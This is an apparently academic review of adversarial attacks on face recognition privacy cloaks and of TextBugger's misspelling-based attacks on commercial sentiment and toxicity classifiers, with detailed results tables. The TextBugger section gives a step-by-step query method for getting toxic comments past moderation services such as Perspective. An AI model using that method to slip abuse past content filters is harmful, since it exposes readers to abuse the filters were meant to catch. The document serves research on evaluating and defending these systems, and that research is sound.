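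They tested two ways a company could exploit this. In each experiment, one person from FaceScrub altered all of their gallery pictures, and the researchers tested whether the model could identify that person in unaltered photos. They repeated this with 20 different people.

A company that knows about the tools can run them itself, since they are public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used Fawkes and LowKey to alter photographs of half the people in FaceScrub, then trained a network to recognize each person in both altered and unaltered pictures. Before this training, the network failed 55% to 77% of the time to identify people who used a cloak, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, the cloaks made no difference. The researchers also trained a detector that found altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use such a detector to discard altered pictures, and the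 police could use one to pick out people who are trying to hide.

A company that knows nothing about cloaking can still overcome it by waiting for better models. The April 2021 update of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the network it used as a surrogate and worked well on several older ones. It failed on MagFace, a face recognition network from March 2021, and on a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP adapted to faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against the adapted CLIP.

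The dates don't fit the argument neatly, since MagFace appeared a month before the Fawkes update and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. These results show that cloaks can fail on kinds of model that their designers didn't include, but they don't measure how protection fades over the years. To measure that, the researchers used ordinary image classification. They attacked four ImageNet networks that were among the best in 2015 and tested the altered images on models from other years. The attack transferred well to models from the same period and hardly at all to much later ones.

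Shan and colleagues had predicted that commercial services would improve and that cloaking would evolve to keep pace. The 2021 update was one such step. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested whether such an update helps people who had already posted pictures cloaked with the old version. The new cloak alone defeated one network every time, but when half of a user's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new one, that network made errors on only 6% of the user's photographs.

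Another possible answer is that companies won't adopt robust models because they make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues adversarially trained one of their own networks, its accuracy on one collection fell from 60.1% to 48.2%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoid this loss by using two models. Their system runs its most accurate model first and uses a robust one only when the first has low confidence, which happens with fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures. The combination was at least as accurate as the better model alone and still resisted the cloaks. Resisting a cloak that can no longer change is also easier than resisting an attacker who adapts to the model, which is the problem adversarial training addresses.

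The researchers note that a tool could add secret randomness for each user, so that a company couldn't learn to undo everyone's cloak from a few examples, but that this would not help against a company that waits. No cloak would help people who already have clean pictures online, either. In the researchers' tests, a single clean picture in the gallery greatly reduced protection. They conclude that people need laws against this use of face recognition rather than better software.

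Their experiments used curated photographs that were already cropped and aligned, and didn't test any commercial service. They establish that protection can't be permanent, but not how long it lasts. The Face-Off pictures still had some effect after two years. Temporary protection has some value for people who would have posted the photographs anyway, but it may harm those who post them only because the tool seems to make it safe.

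Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude attacks in which the user alters the picture to be identified. They say the evader has the advantage in these attacks because the recognition system has to commit to a defence first. This holds for someone who can choose a new disguise for each camera, but less so for Face-Off users, because their uploaded photographs stay on the social network's servers and the network can run newer models on them.

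### Impersonation scores as evidence of privacy

Face-Off, LowKey and Fawkes all report whether a service can still recognize the user. From 2022 to 2026, many papers on privacy tools instead report the confidence score Face++ gives to a match between the protected photograph and a chosen other person.

*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. The tool uses an image generator to make an edit the user asks for, such as new hair colour or glasses, and moves the face's embedding towards that of a target person during the last steps. Wang and colleagues sent the results to Face++ and an Alibaba Cloud service and compared the average confidence that each picture showed the target, counting a higher score as better protection. They don't report either service's score for the comparison that matters most to the user, between the protected photograph and another picture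 of the same person. The identity part of the tool's objective also omits the user's own embedding.

*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) also uses an image generator and reports Face++ scores such as 76.6 and 76.1 for sample pictures. These would count as matches with the target by the thresholds used in the 2018 transfer test on Face++. The method penalizes similarity to the original person while computing the pictures, so they may well avoid matching that person too. But the reported success rate counts only matches with the target, so it doesn't show whether they do.

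Researchers do this partly by convention. Le and Woo (2026) name both kinds of attack in *Machine Pareidolia*, which describes a tool that disguises people by changing their facial expression. They choose the targeted kind "for more efficient protection", following a 2024 paper. Wang and colleagues use the same target people as a 2022 make-up tool, so they can put their results in the same table as those of earlier tools. The practice also seems natural to anyone used to ordinary image classifiers.

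Zhou and colleagues explain why transfer attacks on faces so often produce a picture that matches two people at once, like the second alteration in the example of Anna and Berta. A successful alteration has to move the picture into the region that the system assigns to the target and out of the region that it assigns to the original person. An attacker with full access to the model can make sure it does both. The boundaries of these regions are different in a hidden model, so a picture that only just reaches the target's region may still be inside the original person's.

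Impersonation images made with seven attack methods were also tested for dodging, with each pixel value changed by at most 10 brightness steps and a false accept rate of 0.1%. Against the surrogate itself, between 52% and nearly 100% of the images computed from LFW photographs dodged. Against a different network, the rate never exceeded 18.2% and was often below 2%. In one typical case, impersonation succeeded 25.6% of the time on average against the two hidden networks, while dodging succeeded 2.2% of the time on one and 18.2% on the other.

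Zhou and colleagues then added a dodging term to the objective, which raised the two dodging rates to 3.9% and 26.5% without lowering the impersonation rate. Next, they removed the smallest fifth of the pixel changes, which contributed least to the impersonation, and used the freed pixels for changes that favour dodging. This raised the dodging rates to 5.4% and 32.5%, with impersonation at 26.3%.

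These figures come from faint noise, and tools that redraw part of the face may make it match its owner less closely. But privacy papers usually use a 1% false accept rate, which means a lower threshold than Zhou's, so the gap between impersonation and dodging could be even wider at that rate.

Some laboratory results in these papers do contain evidence about dodging. Wang and colleagues also searched a gallery that held another picture of each user along with the target people. In 58.5% of searches, the best match was the target rather than the user. Their higher figure of 86.0% counts every search in which the target appeared in the top five, even if the user came first.

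Measuring dodging on Face++ requires only a second photograph of the same person. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested 99 photographs this way and found that one existing method protected 61.6% of them, while MI-FGSM protected only 13.1%.

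## Dodging results re-scored through a realistic recognition pipeline

The MI-FGSM alterations protected only 13.1% of photographs on Face++, but 72.0% dodged recognition in the standard test of recent photo privacy papers. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced much of the difference to the image given to the recognition network. Privacy papers usually shrink the whole photograph to the network's input size, while a real system first finds the face, aligns it and crops it. Most of the papers also use match thresholds that don't suit their own preprocessing.

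### Thirteen methods and one set of thresholds

The researchers examined the evaluations of thirteen privacy methods published from 2021 to 2026. They read the evaluation code for ten of them. For the other three, whose evaluation code had not been released, they relied on the attack code or the paper.

| Picture given to the recognition network | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Face found, aligned and cropped | 1 (TIP-IM, 2021) |
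| Rectangle around the face, not aligned | 4 |
| Whole photograph | 7 (one used photographs that were already aligned) |
| Not documented | 1 |

Shrinking the whole photograph works only because the test collections consist of portraits. If a face took up a twentieth of a photograph's width, shrinking the photograph to a width of 112 pixels would leave the face less than six pixels wide.

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each of the standard test networks. The earliest copy Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is in the July 2021 code of Adv-Makeup, a make-up method. Seven later code bases contain the same numbers to six decimal places, and none of the papers explains where they came from.

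The results are not comparable across papers, even when the papers use the same thresholds. Two papers tested the make-up tool AMT-GAN on the same photo collection with the same thresholds, but one reported a success rate of 77.0% against the network IRSE50 and the other reported 53.3%.

### The same files with two front ends

Parlayıcı and colleagues computed alterations on three of the four standard networks (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace), tested them on the fourth, and averaged the results over all four choices of test network. They scored each altered photograph twice, once after shrinking the whole photograph and once after detecting, aligning and cropping the face. For each preprocessing method, they recalculated the thresholds at a false accept rate of 1%. An altered photograph counted as a successful dodge if its similarity to the original was below the threshold.

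The researchers tested two main attacks. MI-FGSM, the momentum method, could change every pixel value by up to 16/255. The other attack, from their own earlier work, uses a neural network to decide how much each pixel may change, up to about 26/255, and concentrates most of the change on the face. The researchers also tested the resulting files on three newer networks that neither attack had used as a surrogate.

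| Attack | Target networks | Whole photograph | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Four standard | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Budget-allocating attack | Four standard | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MI-FGSM | Three newer | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Budget-allocating attack | Three newer | 75.5% | 35.1% |

With aligned faces, MI-FGSM's success rate fell by more than half on the standard networks and almost to zero on the newer ones. The standard networks date from 2016 to 2019, so they poorly represent what a company would run today. The budget-allocating attack's success rate with aligned faces also varied among the newer networks. It was 73.1% against one and 20.5% against another.

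The drop in MI-FGSM's dodging rate depends on how pixel values were normalized for the FaceNet surrogate, which the main test did incorrectly. When the researchers corrected this and computed new alterations, re-scoring lowered the dodging rate on the standard networks from 60.2% to 38.3%, a relative loss of 36% rather than the main test's 56%. On the newer networks, the corrected version still lost between 71% and 93% of its success.

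The dodging rate also falls with alignment code other than the researchers' own, so a quirk in their code doesn't explain the loss. When they repeated the MI-FGSM test with the detector and alignment program of InsightFace, an open-source face recognition library, the rate on one newer network fell from 41.3% to 3.7%.

### Sampling grid and scale

Most of the drop in MI-FGSM's score came from the change in how the program resampled the picture. Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of the realistic front end one at a time. Cropping, which cuts away part of the alteration, lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points, rotation by 1.5, and the resampling change by 26.6. The alteration also misled the detector slightly about the position of the landmarks, which raised the score by 1.8 points.

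Resampling calculates the pixels of the smaller picture from those of the original. The result depends partly on the sampling grid, the positions at which the program reads the original. As a simplified example, suppose an attack changes a row of pixels by +10, −10, +10, −10 and so on, and a program halves the row by keeping every other pixel. The network then receives a row that is brighter by 10 if the program starts with the first pixel, or darker by 10 if it starts with the second. If the program averages neighbouring pixels instead, the alteration disappears.

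To isolate this effect, the researchers shifted the grid by half a pixel of the small image, or about 1.14 pixels of the original, without changing the scale. This shift reduced MI-FGSM's dodging rate against IR152 from 66.0% to 10.5%. The budget-allocating attack lost at most 3.5 points against any network.

In the standard test, the surrogates and the target often share a pixel grid, which makes alterations seem to transfer better than they do. FaceNet is an exception because it takes images of 160 by 160 pixels instead of 112 by 112. In one test, aligning the faces reduced MI-FGSM's success against FaceNet by 9.5 points, compared with 28.5 points when FaceNet used the same grid as the surrogates.

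Fine-grained alterations depend most on the grid. The researchers made MI-FGSM's alteration smoother by computing it at 128 by 128 pixels and enlarging it to 256 by 256. The half-pixel shift then lowered its success rate by 4.5 points instead of 30.0, and smoothing did not reduce the success rate before the shift. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), which addresses the related problem of making photographs useless as training data, also uses smooth patterns that survive resizing.

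Smooth alterations also withstand compression better than fine-grained ones. Saving the files as JPEGs at quality 30 instead of 100 cut MI-FGSM's success rate from 55.9% to 28.7%, but the budget-allocating attack's only from 93.2% to 92.0%. A website that compresses uploads could therefore weaken a fine-grained alteration before anyone runs face recognition on the image.

The budget-allocating attack is more sensitive to scale. Alignment crops a region about 199 pixels wide from a 256-pixel photograph and shrinks it to 112 pixels, which makes the face 1.28 times as large as shrinking the whole photograph would. With everything else fixed, the attack's success rate against IR152 was 95.3% at the original scale, 71.0% at 1.28 times that scale and 52.3% at 1.47 times. Against FaceNet, the success rate never fell below 92%.

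The loss from scale therefore depends on how the photographer framed the face. In the LADN collection, alignment enlarges the face by only 10%, and the budget-allocating attack lost at most 13% of its success on the newer networks. In CelebA-HQ, where alignment enlarges the face by 31%, the loss was as high as 72%. MI-FGSM lost much of its success in both collections.

### One score, two thresholds

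Whole photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, so they are more alike than aligned faces are. A system that compares whole photographs therefore needs a higher threshold to keep the false accept rate at 1%. The table compares the inherited thresholds with ones that Parlayıcı and colleagues calculated from 500 unaltered photographs.

| Network | Inherited threshold | 1% threshold, aligned | 1% threshold, whole | False accepts at inherited threshold, aligned | False accepts at inherited threshold, whole |
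|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The inherited thresholds are roughly right for aligned faces but too low for whole photographs, where they give false accept rates of 2.3% to 5.4% instead of the nominal 1%.

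A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder and impersonation look easier. Suppose IRSE50 gives an altered whole photograph a cosine similarity of 0.28. If the comparison is with the person in the original photograph, dodging fails at the inherited threshold of 0.241, because the score counts as a match, but succeeds at the correct threshold of 0.311. If the comparison is with someone the attacker wants to impersonate, the attack succeeds at 0.241 and fails at 0.311.

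The inherited thresholds understated MI-FGSM's dodging rate on whole photographs, so the drop caused by alignment appeared to be 19.3 points instead of 30.5. For impersonation, correcting the thresholds alone more than halved the success rates of two make-up tools on whole photographs, from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM.

DiffAM's published success rate is 75.8%, but Parlayıcı and colleagues could not reproduce it even with the inherited thresholds, so the published figure would not necessarily halve. With the correct thresholds, alignment made no clear difference to AMT-GAN's impersonation rate and raised DiffAM's by 8.1 points. The evidence that alignment weakens alterations is therefore limited to dodging.

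On one newer network, MI-FGSM dodged 74.7% of the time with whole photographs, 20.0% with aligned faces and 10.0% with unaligned rectangles around the face, which four of the thirteen methods use. The researchers had expected the results for rectangles to fall between the other two. Thresholds calculated for aligned faces also produced more false accepts on rectangles (2.6% to 8.9%) than on whole photographs (1.3% to 2.7%).

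### The paired cosine shift

A drop in the success rate is a poor measure of how much the front end matters, because it depends on the starting rate. With a budget of 8/255, alignment lowered MI-FGSM's dodging rate by only 2.7 points, since the attack had succeeded on just 3.2% of the photographs without it. The drop was 22.2 points at 16/255 and 5.2 points at 32/255, where the attack succeeded on nearly all the photographs.

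Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also report the paired cosine shift, which uses the similarity scores directly:

Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned

Each term is the similarity between an altered photograph and its original after both pass through the named front end. A negative shift means the altered photograph resembles the original more after alignment, so the whole-photograph test overstates the protection.

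The thresholds cancel out of this measure. Let a photograph's margin be the threshold τ minus its similarity, which is positive when it dodges. Between the two front ends, the margin changes by

(τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (cos_aligned − cos_whole)

An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself with either front end, so switching front ends changes its margin by τ_aligned − τ_whole. This change has nothing to do with the attack, and subtracting it leaves Δcos.

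For example, suppose a photograph scores 0.28 on IRSE50 when whole and 0.39 after alignment. With the thresholds in the table, its margin falls from 0.031 to −0.119, so it dodges only in the whole-photograph test. Of the −0.150 change, −0.040 comes from the different thresholds and −0.110 is the paired cosine shift.

Across budgets from 8/255 to 32/255, MI-FGSM's average shift stayed between −0.028 and −0.037. This average is useful for comparing front ends, but it doesn't measure how many people a system would recognize, which also depends on the threshold.

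In the main test, the shift for MI-FGSM was −0.109 on the standard networks and −0.239 on the newer ones. For the budget-allocating attack, the shift was −0.013 on the standard networks and −0.142 on the newer ones, which the researchers describe as 10.7 times larger. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because one of the standard networks, MobileFace, shifted in the opposite direction from the others (+0.136) and pulled the average towards zero. Without MobileFace, the average on the standard networks is −0.063, and the shift on the newer networks is a little over twice as large.

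MobileFace differed from the other three standard networks in five of six combinations of attack and photo collection. This is probably because it gives unusually high similarity scores to whole photographs of different people, which is also why its two 1% thresholds are so far apart. Adjusting for these high scores removed about half of the discrepancy, as it did in a simulation where they were the only cause. For alterations computed through the alignment (described below), the adjustment removed only 15%, which the researchers cannot explain.

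### Face++ and Rekognition

Commercial services have their own front ends. Rekognition, for example, finds the largest face in one picture and compares it with up to 100 faces in the other, according to AWS's *CompareFaces*. Parlayıcı and colleagues sent 99 altered photographs to Face++ and 100 to Rekognition. The table compares the dodging rates with the laboratory results for IR152, which was not used as a surrogate in altering these photographs.

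| Attack | IR152, whole photograph | IR152, aligned face | Face++ | Rekognition, threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Budget-allocating attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |

The aligned test predicted the Face++ results fairly well. But on Rekognition, the budget-allocating attack did far worse than even the aligned test predicted. The front end can't explain all of that gap, and much of it may come from Amazon's unknown recognition model.

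The Rekognition figures also depend on the threshold. The budget-allocating attack's dodging rate was 7% at a threshold of 10 and 32% at a threshold of 90. The researchers couldn't choose a threshold by the usual 1% rule, because none of 300 pairs of different people scored above 10.

On Face++, they used a threshold that gave 1% false accepts on their own 300 pairs. The company's documented threshold for a 0.1% rate falsely accepted five of those pairs, or 1.7%. The sample is small, but the result supports Face++'s advice that customers check its reference thresholds on their own users.

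### TIP-IM and the opposite error

TIP-IM, the only surveyed method whose evaluation aligns faces, comes from Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*. It moves a photograph x away from its owner and towards any of ten other people by minimizing

‖f(x′) − f(t)‖² − ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where f is the surrogate, x′ the altered photograph and t a picture of one of the ten. At each step, the program tries all ten and continues with the most promising one. Zhou and colleagues later combined impersonation and dodging in a similar way.

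In a laboratory search test, Yang and colleagues computed alterations to photographs using ArcFace and tested them on five other networks. The closest match was someone other than the person photographed in 70% to 85% of searches, and one of the ten people chosen as targets in 11% to 70%. They also searched Tencent's service with 20 altered photographs, all of which it had identified before the alteration. A target was the top match in 6 searches and among the top five in 16. The dodging rate was therefore at least 30%, but they don't say how often the person photographed was still the top match in the other 14 searches.

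Because TIP-IM computes its alteration on the aligned face, Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted before running the test that it would do better with aligned faces than with whole photographs. They pasted the altered faces back into the photographs and compared TIP-IM with MI-FGSM and two of its variants, DI-FGSM, which randomly rescales the picture at each step, and TI-FGSM, which produces smoother alterations. The MI-FGSM figures are from the version with the corrected surrogate.

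| Attack | Whole photograph | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |

With whole photographs, TIP-IM comes last by 42 points, but with aligned faces it beats MI-FGSM, even with a smaller budget (12/255 instead of 16/255). When the researchers gave both attacks the same budget and number of steps, the paired cosine shift was +0.184 for TIP-IM and −0.046 for MI-FGSM. The test favours TIP-IM in one respect, because TIP-IM tries ten people at each step and so uses more computation. The researchers also changed some of TIP-IM's original settings, so these success rates are not comparable with those in the 2020 paper.

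### Computing the alteration through the alignment

An attack that changes the whole photograph can also take alignment into account, as LowKey did in 2021. Parlayıcı and colleagues added this to both of their main attacks. At each step, the program computes the surrogate's embedding from the aligned face about half the time and from the whole photograph otherwise. It also moves the landmarks slightly at random, because different detectors place them differently. The table shows the dodging rates before and after this change.

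| Target | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with alignment | Budget-allocating attack | Budget-allocating attack with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard networks, aligned faces | 24.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Three newer networks, aligned faces | 1.9% | 47.3% | 35.1% | 83.9% |
| Face++ | 13.1% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 88.9% |
| Rekognition, threshold 80 | 8% | 54% | 18% | 74% |

Much of the protection suggested by the whole-photograph test was therefore achievable, but only with different alterations. On the standard networks, randomly varying the scale produced about half of the budget-allocating attack's gain, and the other half required alignment. Computing the alterations using only aligned faces worked even better against systems that align faces, but much worse against whole photographs.

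RobFR also computed its alterations on aligned faces. This may be one reason it reached a dodging rate of 76.7% on Microsoft's service with a budget of only 8/255, although the services and thresholds differ.

### Seven face detectors

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker knows the recognition network but not the face detector. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 people with LowKey, TIP-IM and a momentum attack, using ArcFace as both surrogate and target. The photographs were already aligned, and each of seven detectors cropped the face with its own rectangle.

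At least 99% of the photographs dodged recognition when the attack and the target used the same face detector. The rate fell to 22% when LowKey used the MediaPipe detector and the target used OpenCV's. Most other mismatches lowered the rate less, and it stayed at 98% or more among MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace, which crop similar rectangles.

Even when the same detector was used to compute and test an alteration, the altered pixels slightly moved the rectangle it detected around the face. For LowKey, this misalignment raised the average similarity between the altered and original faces from −0.58 to −0.30. Computing the alteration with several detectors and resizing methods made it more reliable, raising LowKey's success against OpenCV's detector from 66% to 90%.

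Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the choice of detector hardly mattered. MI-FGSM's dodging rate was 24.4% with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace. They argue that alignment cancels most of the difference between detectors because it moves the eyes, nose and mouth to the same positions whichever detector is used. That is plausible, but MTCNN and RetinaFace also gave similar results in the test by Croft and colleagues, which had no alignment step. A pair such as MediaPipe and OpenCV would have been a harder test.

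The two studies disagree less about resizing than they seem to. Croft and colleagues found that the formula for calculating the new pixels made little difference when the region and scale stayed the same. The large losses from resampling occurred when those changed.

### Other photographs of the same person

Most of these dodging rates, like those of Tang and colleagues, come from comparing an altered photograph with its own original. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other photographs of 142 people from CelebA-HQ. An altered photograph counted as dodging only if it matched none of up to nine other photographs of the same person. They recalculated the thresholds to keep the false accept rate at 1% for each number of comparison photographs.

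Alignment reduced MI-FGSM's dodging rate from 92.1% to 64.6% in this test, and from 74.7% to 37.2% when the altered photograph was compared with the original. The usual comparison with the original therefore made the remaining protection look weaker than it was. However, some pairs of different photographs might not have matched even without an alteration. The test also doesn't cover searches through a large collection of strangers, like the one in LowKey's test on Rekognition.

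## TextBugger's test of commercial sentiment and toxicity classifiers

An attacker has less room to alter a text than a photograph. People won't notice a pixel that is 3 brightness steps too bright, but words have no comparable scale of small steps. Every change to a text visibly replaces one symbol with another, and replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The perturbation budget usually used for images therefore has no direct counterpart in text. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, instead use edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other.

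Attack methods for images also adapt badly to text. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker who knows the model's parameters can compute how to change those numbers to mislead the model. The result almost never corresponds to an actual word, so the attacker has to use the nearest one. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tried this in *TextBugger* on classifiers they had trained themselves, and it succeeded 25% to 41% of the time. Their own method, which finds and edits the most important words, succeeded 80% to 95% of the time on the same classifiers.

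TextBugger also presents a black-box version of its attack and tests it on commercial services. Some classify text as positive or negative (sentiment analysis), and others classify it as toxic or non-toxic.

### How the attack chooses its edits

The black-box version is a query attack that needs score feedback. It works as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences and send each one to the service separately. Drop those that get a different label from the correct one for the whole text, and sort the rest by the service's confidence.
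2. In the top sentence, delete each word in turn and note how far the confidence falls.
3. Take the word whose deletion mattered most, create five altered versions of it, and keep the version that lowers the confidence in the correct label most.
4. Give up if the text has become too different from the original. Stop with a success if its label has changed. Otherwise continue with the next word, and then with the next sentence.

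The score for word j in a sentence of m words is

Cⱼ = F(w₁, …, wₘ) − F(w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁, …, wₘ)

where F is the service's confidence in the correct label. Suppose a service is 90% confident that a sentence is negative, 55% without the word "terrible" and 89% without the word "movie". The scores are 0.35 and 0.01, so the attack edits "terrible" first.

Deleting a word is a crude test of its importance, because it also changes the context of the remaining words. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *SEP-Attack* to a later attack that ranks words in the same way. They add that the right order shifts as the text changes, whereas TextBugger ranks all the words in a sentence before editing any.

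Four of the five edits misspell the word by inserting a space inside it, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, or replacing a character with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard. The fifth replaces the word with one that typically appears in similar contexts.

Misspellings work because many classifiers of the time looked words up in a fixed dictionary and gave every missing word the same vector. The classifier therefore could not recover the meaning of a misspelled word, even when readers could. Gao and colleagues had already used this idea in DeepWordBug, which Li and colleagues chose as their baseline. Like TextBugger, DeepWordBug uses the classifier's answers to find important words, but it only misspells them and picks the type of misspelling at random. In the original tests, it lowered accuracy by an average of 68% for a network that reads whole words and 48%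 for one that reads single characters.

TextBugger can edit any number of words as long as the cosine similarity between the original and altered texts stays above 0.8. A separate language model converts each text into a vector for this comparison.

### Queries for a 32-word review

One of the test collections consists of short reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with an average length of 32 words. If such a review is a single sentence and the attack has to edit two words, it needs

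1 + 32 + (2 × 5) = 43 queries

for the original text, the 32 deletions and the five versions of each edited word. If the attack tried five different replacement words instead of one, the total would be 51. Square Attack needed an average of 31 to 197 queries on ImageNet, where a picture has about 150,000 values to change. A review has only 32 words, so testing each of them is cheap.

Ranking the sentences first keeps the number of queries low for longer texts. Suppose a review has ten sentences and 216 words, and the attack succeeds after editing three words in the top-ranked sentence. It needs 11 queries to score the review and its sentences, about 22 to score the words in the top sentence, and 15 for the edits, or about 48 in total. Without sentence ranking, scoring every word by deleting it would take 216 queries, before any edits. The version of TextBugger in TextAttack, an open-source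 library for running published attacks, leaves out sentence ranking, so it can need many more queries than the original method.

### Which targets were commercial models

Li and colleagues describe their targets as 15 real-world online systems, ten for sentiment and five for toxicity. For 12 of them, the attacker sent texts to a model that a company had trained and ran on its own servers. Nine of these models classified sentiment (including those of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon) and three classified toxicity (Google's Perspective, ParallelDots and Aylien).

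The other three are less like a hidden commercial service. Two used fastText, free software from Facebook. The researchers downloaded a sentiment model that Facebook had trained on Amazon reviews, and they trained a toxicity model themselves. The third was IBM's Natural Language Classifier, which customers train on their own examples. The researchers trained it on 80% of their collection of toxic and harmless comments and used the rest for testing. The attack didn't use their knowledge of the training data, but the results are for a model trained on the researchers' data rather than a finished IBM product.

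### Results on sentiment services

The table shows the results for IMDB film reviews, which average 216 words. DeepWordBug always edited 10% of the words, while TextBugger stopped as soon as the label changed.

| System | Accuracy, unaltered | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
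| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 57.3% | 97.2% | 8.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 79.6% | 92.0% | 2.2% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 1.4% |
| fastText (run by the researchers) | 86.7% | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| Google Cloud | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% |

TextBugger fooled both Amazon's and Microsoft's services every time, but it changed only 1.2% of an average review (two or three words) to fool Amazon's, compared with 5.7% (about twelve words) for Microsoft's. On the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it succeeded between 86.9% and 98.8% of the time against the nine remote services, usually by changing one or two words.

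Li and colleagues don't define the denominator of their success rate, but it seems to exclude reviews that a service had already mislabelled. TheySay mislabelled 14% of the unaltered reviews, yet DeepWordBug's success rate on it was only 9.5%. If those reviews are excluded, Google's service would still have labelled about a quarter of all reviews correctly after the attack (29.9% of the 85.3% that it had originally got right).

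Some of these services made so many errors even without an attack that fooling them is weak evidence that the attack works. ParallelDots labelled only 54.5% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly, hardly better than guessing.

TextBugger outperforms DeepWordBug partly because it uses more feedback from the service, testing five edits to find which works best. Choosing which words to edit also matters a great deal. Editing 10% of the words at random changed the answers of the researchers' own classifiers at most 2.7% of the time. Random noise was much more effective against the cloud image services that Mao and colleagues tested.

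The most common successful edit was inserting a space on Amazon's and Microsoft's services, and replacing a character on IBM's. Replacing a whole word was among the least used edits, so TextBugger's results come mostly from misspellings.

### Results on toxic comments

For toxicity, the researchers used Wikipedia comments with an average length of 55 words.

| System | Accuracy, unaltered | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger |
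|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |
| IBM (trained by the researchers) | 85.3% | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| fastText (trained by the researchers) | 84.3% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |

Perspective was the most accurate of the five models and the hardest of the three vendor models to fool, although changing about three words fooled it on most comments. Its measured accuracy may be inflated, because the comments come from a public contest organized by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, and the service may have been trained on the same or similar comments.

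Perspective returns only a toxicity score. Li and colleagues treated a score of 22% as 78% confidence that a comment was harmless, which implies a threshold of 50%. A site with a lower threshold would have flagged some of the altered comments that counted as successful attacks.

### Altered texts sent without queries

The researchers also tested a transfer attack. They used the parameters of three classifiers of their own to generate altered texts, then sent those texts to the services. On IMDB reviews, between 14.5% and 31.4% of these texts fooled the commercial services and fastText, compared with 70% to 100% for the query attack on the same systems. On toxic comments, the transfer attack succeeded 23% to 38% of the time on Perspective and up to 54% on ParallelDots.

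Even these rates may overstate how well the alterations transferred. Amazon's service misclassified between 19.0% and 25.1% of the transferred reviews, but it had also misclassified 24.7% of unaltered ones. If the transfer test included reviews that the service already got wrong, the alterations may have caused very few of the errors. The baseline attack's low success rates suggest that the researchers normally excluded such reviews, but the transfer results alone don't show whether they did so in this test.

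An attacker could still run the query attack in some cases where a website does not show its classifier's scores. If the website uses a vendor's standard model, anyone with an account at that vendor can test versions of the text there and post only the final one.

### Human readers and spelling correction

To check whether people still understood the altered texts, Li and colleagues showed 297 paid online workers 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. The workers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They noticed 30.1% of the edits and 38.0% of the ordinary errors in the same material. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to spot and replaced words the hardest.

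The workers judged only whether a text was positive or negative, or toxic or harmless. Readers can usually tell that a 216-word review is negative even if a dozen of its words have become nonsense, so the result doesn't show that each edited sentence kept its meaning. This matters less for abusive comments, because the attacker mainly wants readers to recognize the abuse.

Software can correct misspellings, so Li and colleagues ran the altered texts through a Microsoft spelling checker before sending them to the classifiers. TextBugger's success rate fell from 60.1% to 35.6% on Perspective and from 82.1% to 40.3% on ParallelDots. On IMDB reviews, it fell from 100% to 20.8% on Amazon's service and from 70.1% to 22.2% on Google's. The checker undid fewer than 10% of the word replacements.

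These lower rates understate how often an attacker who knows about the spelling checker would succeed. The researchers computed the edits first and ran the checker on them afterwards. If a service corrected spelling itself, the attacker would see from its scores which edits survived correction and would choose those.

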